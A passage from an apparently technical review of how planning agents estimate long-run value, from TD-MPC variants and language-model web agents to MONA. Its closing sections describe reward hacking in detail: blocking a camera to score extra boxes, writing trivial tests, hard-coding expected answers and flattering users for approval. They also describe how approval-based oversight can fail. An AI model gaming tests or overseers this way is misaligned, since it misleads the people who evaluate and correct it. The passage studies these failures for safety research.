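Systems published in 2026 reduce the problem but do not eliminate it. Evers and colleagues built EfficientTDMPC on BMPC. EfficientTDMPC avoids copying replanned actions whose value is uncertain, and it averages estimates over several planning depths and several world models. It reached BMPC's final average performance in 57 per cent fewer steps, although this figure reflects all the changes together.

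Boyalakuntla and colleagues argue that bringing the policy closer to the planner solves only part of the problem. Their system, PL-MPC, builds on TD-M(PC)². It lowers the terminal value when its value networks disagree, includes more real rewards in the training targets, and gives more weight to actions from successful episodes. PL-MPC did better than TD-M(PC)² on eight of 13 humanoid tasks and worse on five. The average score rose from 98 to 387 on the hardest balancing task and from 199 to 466 on hurdles, but fell from 852 to 658 on running. Results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 255 on the balancing task. The experiments didn't measure how accurate the values were, so they can't show how much of the gain came from correcting the values.

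Ye and Elsheikh (2026), in *DPMPC*, did measure it. They split the error into two parts:

$$\hat V - V^{\text{planner}} = \big(\hat V - V^{\text{policy}}\big) + \big(V^{\text{policy}} - V^{\text{planner}}\big).$$

The first bracket is the network's error in estimating the policy's return, and the second is the policy's return minus the planner's. If the policy earns 20, the planner earns 60 and the network's estimate is 50, the brackets are +30 and −40. The estimate is 150 per cent too high for the policy but 17 per cent too low for the planner. Researchers can therefore find that the same network overestimates or underestimates, depending on which return they compare it with.

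Ye and Elsheikh argue that imitation can't remove the second part if the policy is too simple. The policies in TD-MPC2 and BMPC represent each number in the action with a single bell curve. At one point in a pendulum task, pushing as hard as possible in either direction worked almost equally well, while actions in between did worse. The planner chose one extreme in 52 per cent of cases and the other in 48 per cent. A single bell curve that covers both will be centred on the worse actions between them. DPMPC instead uses a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise and can represent both choices.

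They measured errors at 50 states along each planner's path, following the planner 50 times from each state to find its true average return. These are the average errors on humanoid running, as a percentage of that return:

| Training steps | BMPC | BOOM | DPMPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 82% | 69% | 51% |
| 1.2 million | 55% | 59% | 6.5% |
| 2 million | 76% | 29% | 6.8% |

BOOM is a 2025 system whose policy learns both to imitate the planner and to choose high-value actions. The percentages count both overestimates and underestimates and use the planner's return, so they are not comparable with Lin and colleagues' 2,159 per cent for the same task. The differences were smaller on Dog Run, where the errors after 4 million steps were about 5 per cent for BMPC, 10 per cent for BOOM and 1 per cent for DPMPC.

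DPMPC also scored higher, averaging 745 on seven humanoid tasks, 12 per cent above BOOM and 57 per cent above BMPC. Replacing its diffusion policy with a bell-curve policy made learning on humanoid running much slower and less reliable. But Ye and Elsheikh did not report the value error for this version, and DPMPC differs from BMPC in two other ways: it stores several plans for each state and gives more weight to better actions. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement in value accuracy comes from the diffusion policy. Ye and Elsheikh attribute part of the remaining value error to the stored plans, which lag behind the planner as it improves.

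## What stands in for the long run when a language-model agent plans?

TD-MPC2 and its successors learn their terminal values from rewards that arrive at every step. An agent that orders goods on a website gets no reward until it succeeds or fails at the end, so it needs another way to judge each click before then. Agents that plan with a language model usually use a language model's rating.

### Propose, imagine, score, act

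Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, describe their web agent, WebDreamer, as a form of MPC. At each step it goes through the same cycle:

1. A language model proposes several actions, and a second pass drops the irrelevant ones.
2. For each remaining action, a model predicts in a short description what would change on the page.
3. GPT-4o rates each predicted outcome as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages these ratings over several predictions.
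4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

WebDreamer predicts the outcomes of actions because it can't safely try them on a live website, where an order or a new account may be impossible to undo.

In Gu and colleagues' formal description, the reward is 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. Before the last step, every candidate earns no reward within the horizon, so the rating is the agent's entire objective. Without discounting, the true optimal value of a page is the highest achievable probability of completing the task from there. The rating doesn't measure this probability, since two pages that look on track both get 0.5 even if one leads to success 90 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent.

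Gu and colleagues found that WebDreamer worked best with a horizon of one step, so the rating has to account for everything after a single click. One reason the short horizon worked best may be that WebDreamer describes predicted outcomes in plain language. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models that predict outcomes as text, reports that these descriptions deteriorate faster over longer horizons than the alternatives Gu and colleagues tried.

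WebDreamer completed 37 of 100 tasks on real websites, while an agent without lookahead completed 26. On 233 tasks in a sandbox, WebDreamer completed 23.6 per cent, compared with 17.6 per cent without lookahead. A search that tried actions on the pages themselves, and reset the sandbox to go back, completed 26.2 per cent but took more than four times as long.

In *LLMPC* (Maher, 2025), the language model proposes whole plans and an ordinary formula scores them. In one test, the planner pushes a mass on a spring towards a goal, using plans that cover three steps. The formula penalizes effort at every step but distance from the goal only at the last, so the terminal cost is the only reason to move towards the goal. When GPT-4o-mini proposed a single plan, its cost was on average 8.21 times that of the exact solution. With the best of 15 proposals, the ratio was 1.30. The planner and the exact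 solution use the same formula, so this gap comes entirely from the search for plans.

Maher also had GPT-4o plan trips between cities. Each plan covers the entire trip, so nothing lies beyond the horizon, and a program can check every constraint. Over seven rounds of feedback from that program, the success rate rose from 14.5 to 44.6 per cent.

The agent that Lu and colleagues built uses a language model's ratings from 0 to 100 instead of such a formula. It converts a rating of $C$ into a weight proportional to $e^{-C/10}$, so a candidate rated 10 gets about 20 times the weight of one rated 40. In a final call, the model receives the weights and picks the action. It chose a candidate with the highest weight in about 80 per cent of decisions.

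Ranking candidates accounted for only a small part of the agent's advantage over a simple agent without lookahead. With the Gemma-4-26B model, the agent solved 65.7 per cent of the ALFWorld household tasks on its first attempt when it could consider up to eight candidates, and 60.4 per cent when it had only one and so nothing to rank. The simple agent solved 20.1 per cent. Most of the improvement must therefore come from other parts of the system, such as its memory of earlier attempts and the extra calls to the model before each action.

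### What if the score ignores the future?

Neither WebDreamer nor Lu and colleagues' agent uses ratings trained to predict long-run success. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how badly such scores can mislead an agent. It models step-by-step reasoning as a *greedy policy*, which scores the available actions and always takes the highest-scoring one.

For any scoring rule that prefers action $a$ to action $b$ in some state, Wang and colleagues construct an environment in which $a$ leads to a dead end and $b$ leads to a reward of $M$ one step later. The greedy policy takes $a$ and earns nothing, and $M$ can be arbitrarily large.

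Considering more plans at once does not fix this. *Beam search* keeps a fixed number of partial plans, those with the highest total scores so far, and drops the rest. If it keeps eight, nine worthless actions that score 1 will push out a good action that scores 0. The search drops the good action at the first step, before it can count the reward that comes later. A wider beam can fail in the same way if there are more worthless actions.

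Looking further ahead helps only if the reward is close enough. Suppose a planner adds up the actual rewards over the next $k$ steps, treats everything later as zero, and uses the score to break ties. Wang and colleagues place it at a series of forks. At each one, both routes pay nothing for $k$ steps, and then the good route pays $R_{\max}$, the largest possible reward for a step. The planner sees a tie, and the score sends it the wrong way. By the time the reward would have come into view, it is already on the other route, like the driver at the start who could see only 200 metres. Over an episode of $T$ steps, it loses

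$$R_{\max}\left\lfloor \frac{T-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. In a 31-step episode with rewards of up to 1, the loss is 10 with two steps of lookahead, 5 with five steps and still 1 with 29.

The proofs by Wang and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that planning can't be reduced to step-by-step reasoning. Each proof uses an environment in which the score is wrong, and Wang and colleagues state that they do not assume the score contains any information about future reward. As the opening section showed, a greedy policy that scores actions by their true optimal value needs no search. Lookahead also fails if the reward lies one step beyond its reach. The important difference is therefore whether the score contains information about the future, and only experiments can show how much a language model's scores contain.

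For their experiments, Wang and colleagues built FLARE, a planner that uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate three-step paths. A language model compares several paths and rates each one as a whole, and FLARE assigns that rating to every action on the path. FLARE then carries out one action and plans again. The rating still stands in for whatever happens after the third step.

In the main test, agents answered questions using a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts that links items by their relations. The agent follows one relation at each step. To find where a film's director was born, for example, it moves from the film to the director to the birthplace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions, averaged over four language models and two agent designs. The last two columns combine results across datasets.

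| Method | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA | Fell for a trap at the first step | Recovered after its first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 59.8 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 55.6 | 5.4 |
| Beam search, 8 plans | 63.3 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 71.9 | 11.4 |
| Two-step lookahead | 66.5 | 84.7 | 81.6 | 23.6 | 22.4 |
| FLARE | 71.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 17.8 | 29.7 |

The traps are actions that have the best immediate score but lead to a bad part of the graph. Beam search chose them more often than the greedy policy did, although it answered more questions correctly. Since traps by definition have high immediate scores, methods that rely on such scores are bound to do badly on this measure.

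The improvement in correct answers is more informative. In one of the two agent designs, LLaMA 8B with FLARE answered 73.9 per cent of the CWQ questions correctly, while the much larger GPT-4o with greedy choice answered 68.6 per cent. But CWQ questions typically need only two to four steps and WebQSP questions one or two, so a three-step simulation often reaches the answer. As with the Eight Puzzle, search may help here mainly because it reaches states that are easy to evaluate.

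On ALFWorld, where tasks take longer, FLARE raised a simple agent's success rate from 61.3 to 77.8 per cent. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but did not search, reached 77.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues describe such training as planning done in advance and stored in the model's parameters. This result is consistent with the objection to their proofs, because a model that has learned which actions lead to success needs less search to find them.

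### When more search discards the right answer

Research on mathematical reasoning has tested scores that do predict the long run. A *verifier* is a model that rates partial solutions so that a search can continue the promising ones. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares two types. One predicts whether the latest step is correct, and the other predicts the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1, that probability is the value function of the model that writes the solutions.

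In Yu and colleagues' search, a language model writes several possible next steps, the verifier ranks them, and only the best partial solutions continue. They compared this with having the model write the same number of complete solutions independently. They counted a problem as solved if at least one solution was correct.

The search was clearly better with a single solution, but its lead disappeared as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the search that checked individual steps began more than 20 points ahead. With 16 solutions it was behind, and with 32 it was behind by about 5 points. On MATH, a harder set, it took only four solutions for independent attempts to overtake the search that predicted final success, and with 32 they led by about 20 points.

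The table shows the search's lead in percentage points on MATH, for the model DeepSeekMath 7B. Negative numbers mean that independent attempts did better:

| The verifier predicts | Solutions | Easiest problems (level 1) | Level 3 | Hardest problems (level 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final success | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Final success | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Correct step | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
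| Correct step | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an independent attempt solves any problem with probability 0.1. The search always solves 60 per cent of problems, but on the rest the verifier always ranks the valid partial solutions too low. With one attempt, the search solves 60 per cent of problems and independent sampling solves 10 per cent. Independent sampling solves 61 per cent with nine attempts and 97 per cent with 32. The search stays at 60 per cent because each new solution has to pass the same verifier.

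Yu and colleagues checked whether real searches fail this way, using a search guided by predictions of final success. They had the model write 4 or 16 continuations from each partial solution, and they called the partial solution valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the search's failures, valid partial solutions were available at some step and the search discarded all of them. In the remaining failures, the model had not written a valid one. Discarding every valid partial solution is the beam-search failure in Wang and colleagues' proof, but here it happened on ordinary problems with a verifier trained to predict success.

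Training a verifier on the long-run outcome is therefore not enough to prevent the failure, though it may reduce it. At 32 solutions, the verifier that predicts final success lost less ground than the one that checks steps on MATH, but it lost more on GSM8K, and the two verifiers learned from different data. Both did worse on problems harder than any in their training data. When the hardest level was left out of training, the search guided by predicted success trailed by 32.8 points on problems at that level, instead of 23.9.

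Counting a problem as solved when any of 32 solutions is right also favours independent sampling. Without another way to check answers, picking out the right solution again takes a verifier. The comparison is most relevant to tasks where a program can check the finished result. Yu and colleagues tried two simple ways of relying less on the verifier during the search, and both helped.

### Does imagining the next step help?

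WebDreamer's results suggest that predicting the next page helps an agent choose. But the predictions also give its scorer more text about each action, and the text itself might help. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (November 2026) separates the effect of prediction from that of added text with a method borrowed from medical trials. It kept a planner like WebDreamer fixed and changed only the note accompanying each candidate action, and some of the notes were placebos with no useful information.

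They collected 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld games. Each offered four actions, one of which was impossible in the current situation. A conventional planning program with full knowledge of the game worked out which action was best. The language model rated each action from 1 to 9, and the agent took the one with the highest rating. These are the percentages of correct choices:

| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
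|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Meaningless text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its predictions, swapped between actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| What would really happen | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

True observations raised accuracy by 8 to 11 points. The model's own predictions changed it by −1.2 to +0.1 points, no more than the placebo did. Swapping the predictions between actions reduced accuracy by 5 to 8 points, so the notes did affect the scores.

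A wrong prediction can make the agent choose a useless action, as in one decision by Llama-3.1-8B. The agent is standing at a garbage can, where it has just seen the CD it needs. Without notes on what each action would do, taking the CD gets the highest rating, 7.34, and going to the garbage can gets 6.82. The model then predicts that going to the garbage can will reveal the CD, which raises that action's rating to 7.47, and the agent chooses it. The action would actually do nothing, since the agent is already there. With the correct outcome in the notes, its rating falls to 5.04.

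Llama-3.1-8B predicted success for 86 per cent of the impossible actions. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter of them, but their better predictions didn't help. The impossible actions they recognised were mostly ones they had already rated lowest without a note. Predictions from another model could help if they contained new information. Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5.0 points, while Llama's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models.

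The results for whole games look very different. The researchers ran 134 new games of up to 40 steps, in which the agent proposed its own actions. These are the percentages of games it completed:

| Note attached to each action | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| No ratings, the agent simply acts | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| None | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| The purpose of the action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| What the agent last saw at that place | 87.3 | 72.4 |
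| The model's own prediction | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| What would really happen | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Qwen's own predictions raised its success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 per cent, about as much as true observations did. These predictions do not improve a single decision, so why do they help so much over a game?

The researchers' explanation is that a prediction restates, for the scorer, what the model already knows. In the first experiment, half the decisions came within the first three steps, and the scorer could easily take that short history into account. In a longer game, an action such as "go to shelf 4" doesn't show that the agent has already searched shelf 4, but the prediction does because it repeats what the agent saw there. With predictions, the share of Qwen's moves that returned to a place it had already visited fell from 39 to 32 per cent, and its games took 13.7 steps instead of 17.3.

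In one game, the agent had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched twelve shelves, two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same shelves again and failed. With predictions, it tried an armchair, a sofa and several other places, found the watch in a drawer and finished in 16 steps. The model had wrongly predicted a watch at the armchair, but the predictions still led the agent to search new places. Overall, when the agent followed a prediction that it would find the target somewhere new, the target was there 32 per cent of the time. Without notes, the agent found the target on 16 per cent of its first visits to a place.

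The results for notes that only repeat an earlier observation support this explanation. These notes contain no predictions, yet they account for 6.0 of the 9.0 points that Qwen gained. But the prompts contain at most the last ten steps, so late in a game the notes may also restore information that is no longer in the scorer's prompt.

The procedure did not help Gemma, which completed 104 games by simply acting. It completed fewer when it used its ratings without notes, and adding its own predictions only brought it back to 103. Even with true observations, it completed no more than 104. A perfect prediction covers only one step, so the rest of the task still depends on the rating, and Gemma evidently rated its own proposals poorly. The researchers ran the games with only one random seed, so differences of a few games mean little.

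WebDreamer's gain on real websites may come partly from the same effect, since its predictions also describe each action to the scorer. But the predictions must have contained some useful information, because the improvement in the sandbox disappeared when Gu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's predictions with those of the untrained Qwen2-VL-7B and kept GPT-4o as the scorer.

### Do models act on the moves they look ahead to?

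Reasoning models write long texts before they answer, and in a game these texts often work through several moves and replies. Such a model might plan ahead without a separate scorer. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether this lookahead affects the move the model chooses.

In one study, 27 models played four-in-a-row, in which two players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, GPT-5 converted each reasoning text into a tree of the moves the model had considered. For a sample of 140 texts, these trees closely matched the ones a person had drawn.

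The models did not look far ahead. The deepest line in each text averaged 1.0 to 3.5 half-moves, depending on the model. Earlier research had estimated that people playing this game look four to six half-moves ahead, although it inferred those figures from the players' moves rather than from a text. Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for this, looking deeper made no difference to the win rate.

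They then tried to predict each model's choice from its own tree. They rated positions with a simple formula that counts pieces near the centre and unfinished lines, and fitted its weights to each model's choices. One method applied the formula to the position right after each first move and ignored everything deeper. Another applied it to the last position in every branch of the tree and worked back by minimax. The first method predicted the choices better for all 13 models with enough data. When only one of the two was right, it was the first in 1,236 cases and the second in 512. A third method could give deeper positions any weight from 0 to 1, and the best weight was close to zero for every model.

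This doesn't prove that the models ignored what they wrote about later moves. A text may mention only one or two of the opponent's possible replies, so working back through an incomplete tree can give misleading values. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the models may use later moves in some way other than minimax.

To test this more directly, they deleted parts of three models' reasoning and had each model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move, along with the final conclusion, changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of cases. When they restored only the paragraphs about the move and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5 to 4.5 per cent of cases. Also restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference.

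A paragraph that calls a move strong may rest on deeper analysis the model wrote earlier, and deleting that analysis doesn't remove its influence on the paragraph. Still, the two experiments together suggest that the models choose much like a planner that looks one move ahead and relies on its judgement of the resulting position. The quality of that judgement mattered. How heavily a model weighted its opponent's threats relative to its own predicted how often it won, and no other fitted weight in the shallow method did.

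Chen and colleagues point out that relying on shallow analysis might even be sensible, because a model that often makes mistakes when it imagines positions several moves ahead may do better to ignore those positions.

### Which models do these results describe?

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | GPT-4o, with Qwen2-VL 7B and 72B and a specially trained 7B model as alternative predictors |
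| Maher | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o |
| Yu and colleagues | Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B |
| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA 8B and 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o |
| Chen and colleagues | 14 models with readable reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi-K2 and GPT-OSS-120B |
| Lu and colleagues | Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-9B and GPT-5.4-mini |
| *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B |

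Most of these models are small, and several are years old. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 played in the four-in-a-row tournament, but their developers release only summaries of their reasoning, so Chen and colleagues could not analyse it. None of the studies covers the strongest agents of late 2026, which can complete software tasks that would take a person a day. We can't assume that those agents are equally short-sighted.

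There are two reasons to expect differences. First, reinforcement learning on whole tasks can build information about later success into the model, as the ALFWorld result of 77.4 per cent without search suggests. Such an agent may have no separate score, which would make its estimate of the long run hard to inspect. Second, a programming agent can run its code and undo a change that fails, so it can often replace a predicted outcome with a real one. In the placebo experiment, real outcomes were what improved individual decisions. But both pieces of evidence come from ALFWorld, and in half of the placebo experiment's decisions the best plan needed at most three more steps.

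## Does a short planning horizon keep an agent from pursuing long-run aims?

*Reward hacking* means earning a high measured reward in a way the designer did not want. Some hacks need preparation, such as blocking a sensor or making a test easier, which gains the agent nothing until later. An agent that looks only one step ahead seems to have no reason to prepare, so some AI safety researchers hope that short horizons can prevent such hacks, including ones that nobody would notice.

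A short planning horizon does not keep an agent from pursuing long-run aims if its terminal value accounts for later rewards. A one-step planner that uses the optimal value function $V^*$ as its terminal value makes the same choices as an agent that plans over an infinite horizon. If hacking increases long-run reward, $V^*$ includes that increase.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in a small simulated world called Camera Dropbox. An agent on a four-by-four grid is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

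Suppose the agent is one push away from finishing, and that the hack would take 20 steps from there. These are a one-step planner's scores with three different terminal values:

| Terminal value | Push the box in now | Step away to block the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| $V^*$ for the measured reward | 0.99 | −0.01 + 1.81 = 1.80 |
| A forecast of progress on the intended task | 0.99 | −0.01 + 0.98 = 0.97 |

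The planner looks one step ahead in every row, but with $V^*$ as the terminal value it sets out to block the camera. A terminal value of zero prevents this only because the hole is so close. From further away, no single step earns anything, so the agent has no reason to approach the box unless the forecast supplies the terminal value. The forecast assigns 0.98 to the state after stepping away, because the agent could still walk back and finish properly in two steps.

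Whether a short planning horizon keeps an agent from pursuing long-run aims depends on where its terminal value comes from. TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead, but it learns its terminal value from rewards that arrive much later. If those rewards could be hacked, the short horizon would not keep the agent from hacking them.

### Replacing outcomes with a forecast

MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its immediate reward plus the value of everything that follows. MONA replaces the value of what follows with an overseer's forecast:

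$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \big[\, r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \,\big].$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the *approval*, which estimates how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written formula or another model, and may study an action for as long as necessary. The only restriction is that the approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. In a one-step planner, $r^A$ would replace the discounted terminal value.

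The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014), in which an agent, Arthur, estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. A later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, writes this as choosing the action $a$ that maximises $V(a)$, how good the operator would consider $a$ on reflection. Christiano expected such an agent to fail more gracefully than one with a fixed goal. If Hugh rated actions carelessly, Arthur would do mediocre work, but it wouldn't energetically pursue a slightly wrong goal.

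Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what an agent has an incentive to control under each kind of training. They draw arrows from the action to the state it leads to, from that state to its reward and approval, and from each state to the next. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to a quantity in its training objective.

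Ordinary training counts all later rewards, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. MONA's objective contains only the immediate reward and the approval. Later states affect neither of them, so the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

This proof no longer applies if the overseer waits to see what happens before approving an action, because arrows then run from later states to the approval and the incentive returns. Even without such arrows, the agent has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action look useful. The theorem also covers only what training encourages, and an agent may still do things that training didn't encourage.

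### Short in training, not in planning

MONA limits how far back training carries credit for a good result, but not how far ahead the trained agent looks when it acts. A language model trained this way could reason through twenty future steps before choosing an action, if this helped it find actions the overseer approves of. TD-MPC2 is the reverse case, with a short planning horizon and a long training horizon.

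The two kinds of horizon are closely related mathematically. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version of MONA that optimises over several steps. With $H$ steps, its objective is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k\, r^I(s_k,a_k) + r^A(s_H,a_H).$$

This is the short-horizon planner's objective with approval as its terminal value, except that the approval is not discounted and also rates the next action. A policy that maximised this objective perfectly would choose the same actions as that planner. In Camera Dropbox the policy and the planner coincide, because the main experiments use no neural network. Instead, the program works backwards through $H$ steps from every state and takes the best first action.

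A trained neural network only approximates such a policy, and the objective is little help in predicting what the network will do in situations unlike those in training. The network is also harder to correct than a planner, because it has to be retrained, while a designer can replace a planner's terminal value before its next decision.

### Writing tests that are easy to pass

In the test-writing experiment, a language model solved short programming problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests for its program, and a second model graded whether they were valid and correct. It then wrote the program and earned a reward for the share of those tests that passed, minus a small penalty for length. The grader was not instructed to check whether the tests covered the whole problem, so the model could make the second step easier by writing tests that were correct but trivial.

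Suppose the grader gives full marks to both trivial and thorough tests, and the program then passes all the trivial tests but only 70 per cent of the thorough ones. The grade counts for a tenth as much as the program's score. If we ignore the length penalty, ordinary training credits the first step with $0.1 + 1 = 1.1$ for trivial tests and $0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8$ for thorough ones. MONA credits it with 0.1 in both cases.

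Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, ten times with ordinary training and ten times with MONA. They told it to act as a bad programmer so that training had room to improve it. After about 500 training steps, the model with ordinary training typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The model with ordinary training earned a higher measured reward than the model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

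The grades in this experiment are a weak example of approval. If trivial and thorough tests get the same grade, MONA does not favor either. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, raised this objection with Lindner, one of MONA's designers. Trivial tests are the shortest to write, so a model might produce them anyway.

Lindner replied that the grader probably favoured thorough tests slightly despite its instructions, much as a human reviewer would find ten identical tests odd. The team had not tried a grader that judged correctness alone. Both training methods used the same grader, so the comparison shows that carrying credit back from the second step caused the hack, but not how well MONA would work with an overseer who saw nothing wrong with trivial tests.

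### A longer horizon finds the hack

Camera Dropbox allows a more direct test, because the experimenters can change the horizon and the quality of the approval separately. They first worked out the best policy for an ideal reward, which gives 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for each further box. They then used that policy's value function as the approval and added random noise to make it less accurate. The agent's measured reward still increased with every box.

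With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and did not hack. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera more often. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. One step of progress typically changes the true value by only 0.01, so even a little noise can hide which move is better. A longer plan can reach the reward of 1 for a box, which is much easier to distinguish from noise.

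Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough to do the task well but too short for the hack. In a version where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, harder hacks allowed longer safe horizons. In practice, a designer would have trouble finding a safe horizon, because they usually don't know what hacks exist or how many steps they take.

The results for longer horizons are harder to interpret because, according to the appendix, the program adds the approval to the reward at every planned step, whereas the formula above adds it only at the end. This can reward delay. In the earlier example, pushing the box in at once scores 0.99, but stepping away and back scores $0.97 + 0.98 = 1.95$ over two steps because the agent collects the approval twice. Repeated approval may therefore explain some of the effect of a longer horizon. It can't explain all of it, since a planner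 with a full-length horizon and no approval would hack the measured reward anyway.

A longer horizon does not always make an agent more dangerous or more effective. In a three-step example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 because the path with the better first step happens to end well. An agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because it chooses a path that looks better over two steps but ends badly.

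In March 2026, Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, checked the main comparison and tried approval that a program had to learn. The first two columns come from result files that the original team had released, so they confirm the published figures but are not a fresh training run:

| | Ordinary training | MONA, ideal approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked the reward | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
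| Did the intended task | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | About 1 million | About 1 million | 1,536 |

The agent with learned approval never hacked, but it also failed at the task in about 88 per cent of runs. Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that the absence of hacking may reflect too little training. Most of the settings had only one run. The learned approval was the predicted probability of intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of a hack. Learning to predict hacks requires labelled examples of them, but MONA is supposed to work even when nobody can recognise hacks.

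The ideal approval has a similar limitation, because it comes from a reward that already penalises the second box. Ordinary training on that reward would not have produced the hack either. The experiment shows that a short horizon can stop a flawed reward from overriding good approval, but not whether people can supply approval that good for tasks they don't fully understand.

### How much may the overseer know about the outcome?

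Farquhar and colleagues argue that MONA can perform well because it produces an optimal policy when the approval equals $V^*$. But that policy is optimal for the measured reward, so in Camera Dropbox it would block the camera.

An approval that predicts the measured reward too well therefore brings the hack back. They list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer produces the approval | Main drawback |
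|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally, and asks whether the action would help | Rules out plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Judges how useful the action would be if the agent carried on | Rules out plans whose point the overseer can't see |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
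| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the resulting reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world | The same as ordinary training |

The two simulator methods are versions of rollout. A more accurate rollout improves a controller with a sound cost function, but when the reward is flawed, accuracy about future reward makes the approval unsafe. In one of the team's experiments, reward hacking returned when they computed the approval from simulated outcomes.

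Farquhar and colleagues expect the second method in the table to be the right choice in many cases, because people can often judge a plan they could not have carried out themselves.

### Lost performance

Approval limits the agent to plans that make sense to the overseer. Christiano calls the agent Arthur and the overseer Hugh, and writes that the quality of the decisions depends on "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". If Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

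Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn a move like move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

Filan doubts that this move is a good example, because Lee thought about it at length and the commentators soon began to see its point. Some openings introduced by Go programs are better examples, since people understand them only after following the play for about ten moves. Filan suggests training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how much better than the amateur it becomes. This would directly test how much performance is lost, in a game whose reward is exactly right.

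Christiano also suggested making the overseer, Hugh, much more capable than one person in a hurry by giving him more time, computers and assistants, and by letting earlier agents help oversee later ones. Lindner argues that judging an idea is easier than inventing it, citing student research proposals that Lindner often recognises as excellent but could not have thought of. An agent trained on such judgements could become a better researcher than its overseer, although Lindner does not claim that it would match the best possible result of ordinary training.

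How much performance an agent loses by planning over a short horizon depends on whether the measured reward reflects what its developers want. In the test-writing experiment, MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. The team nevertheless advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still detect and correct those systems' hacks before the hacks did serious harm.

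### Hacks that need only one step

MONA does not prevent a hack that the agent can complete in a single step. In the test-writing experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long programs, rather than MONA, discouraged this. Telling users what they want to hear is another example, because a single flattering answer can earn immediate approval.

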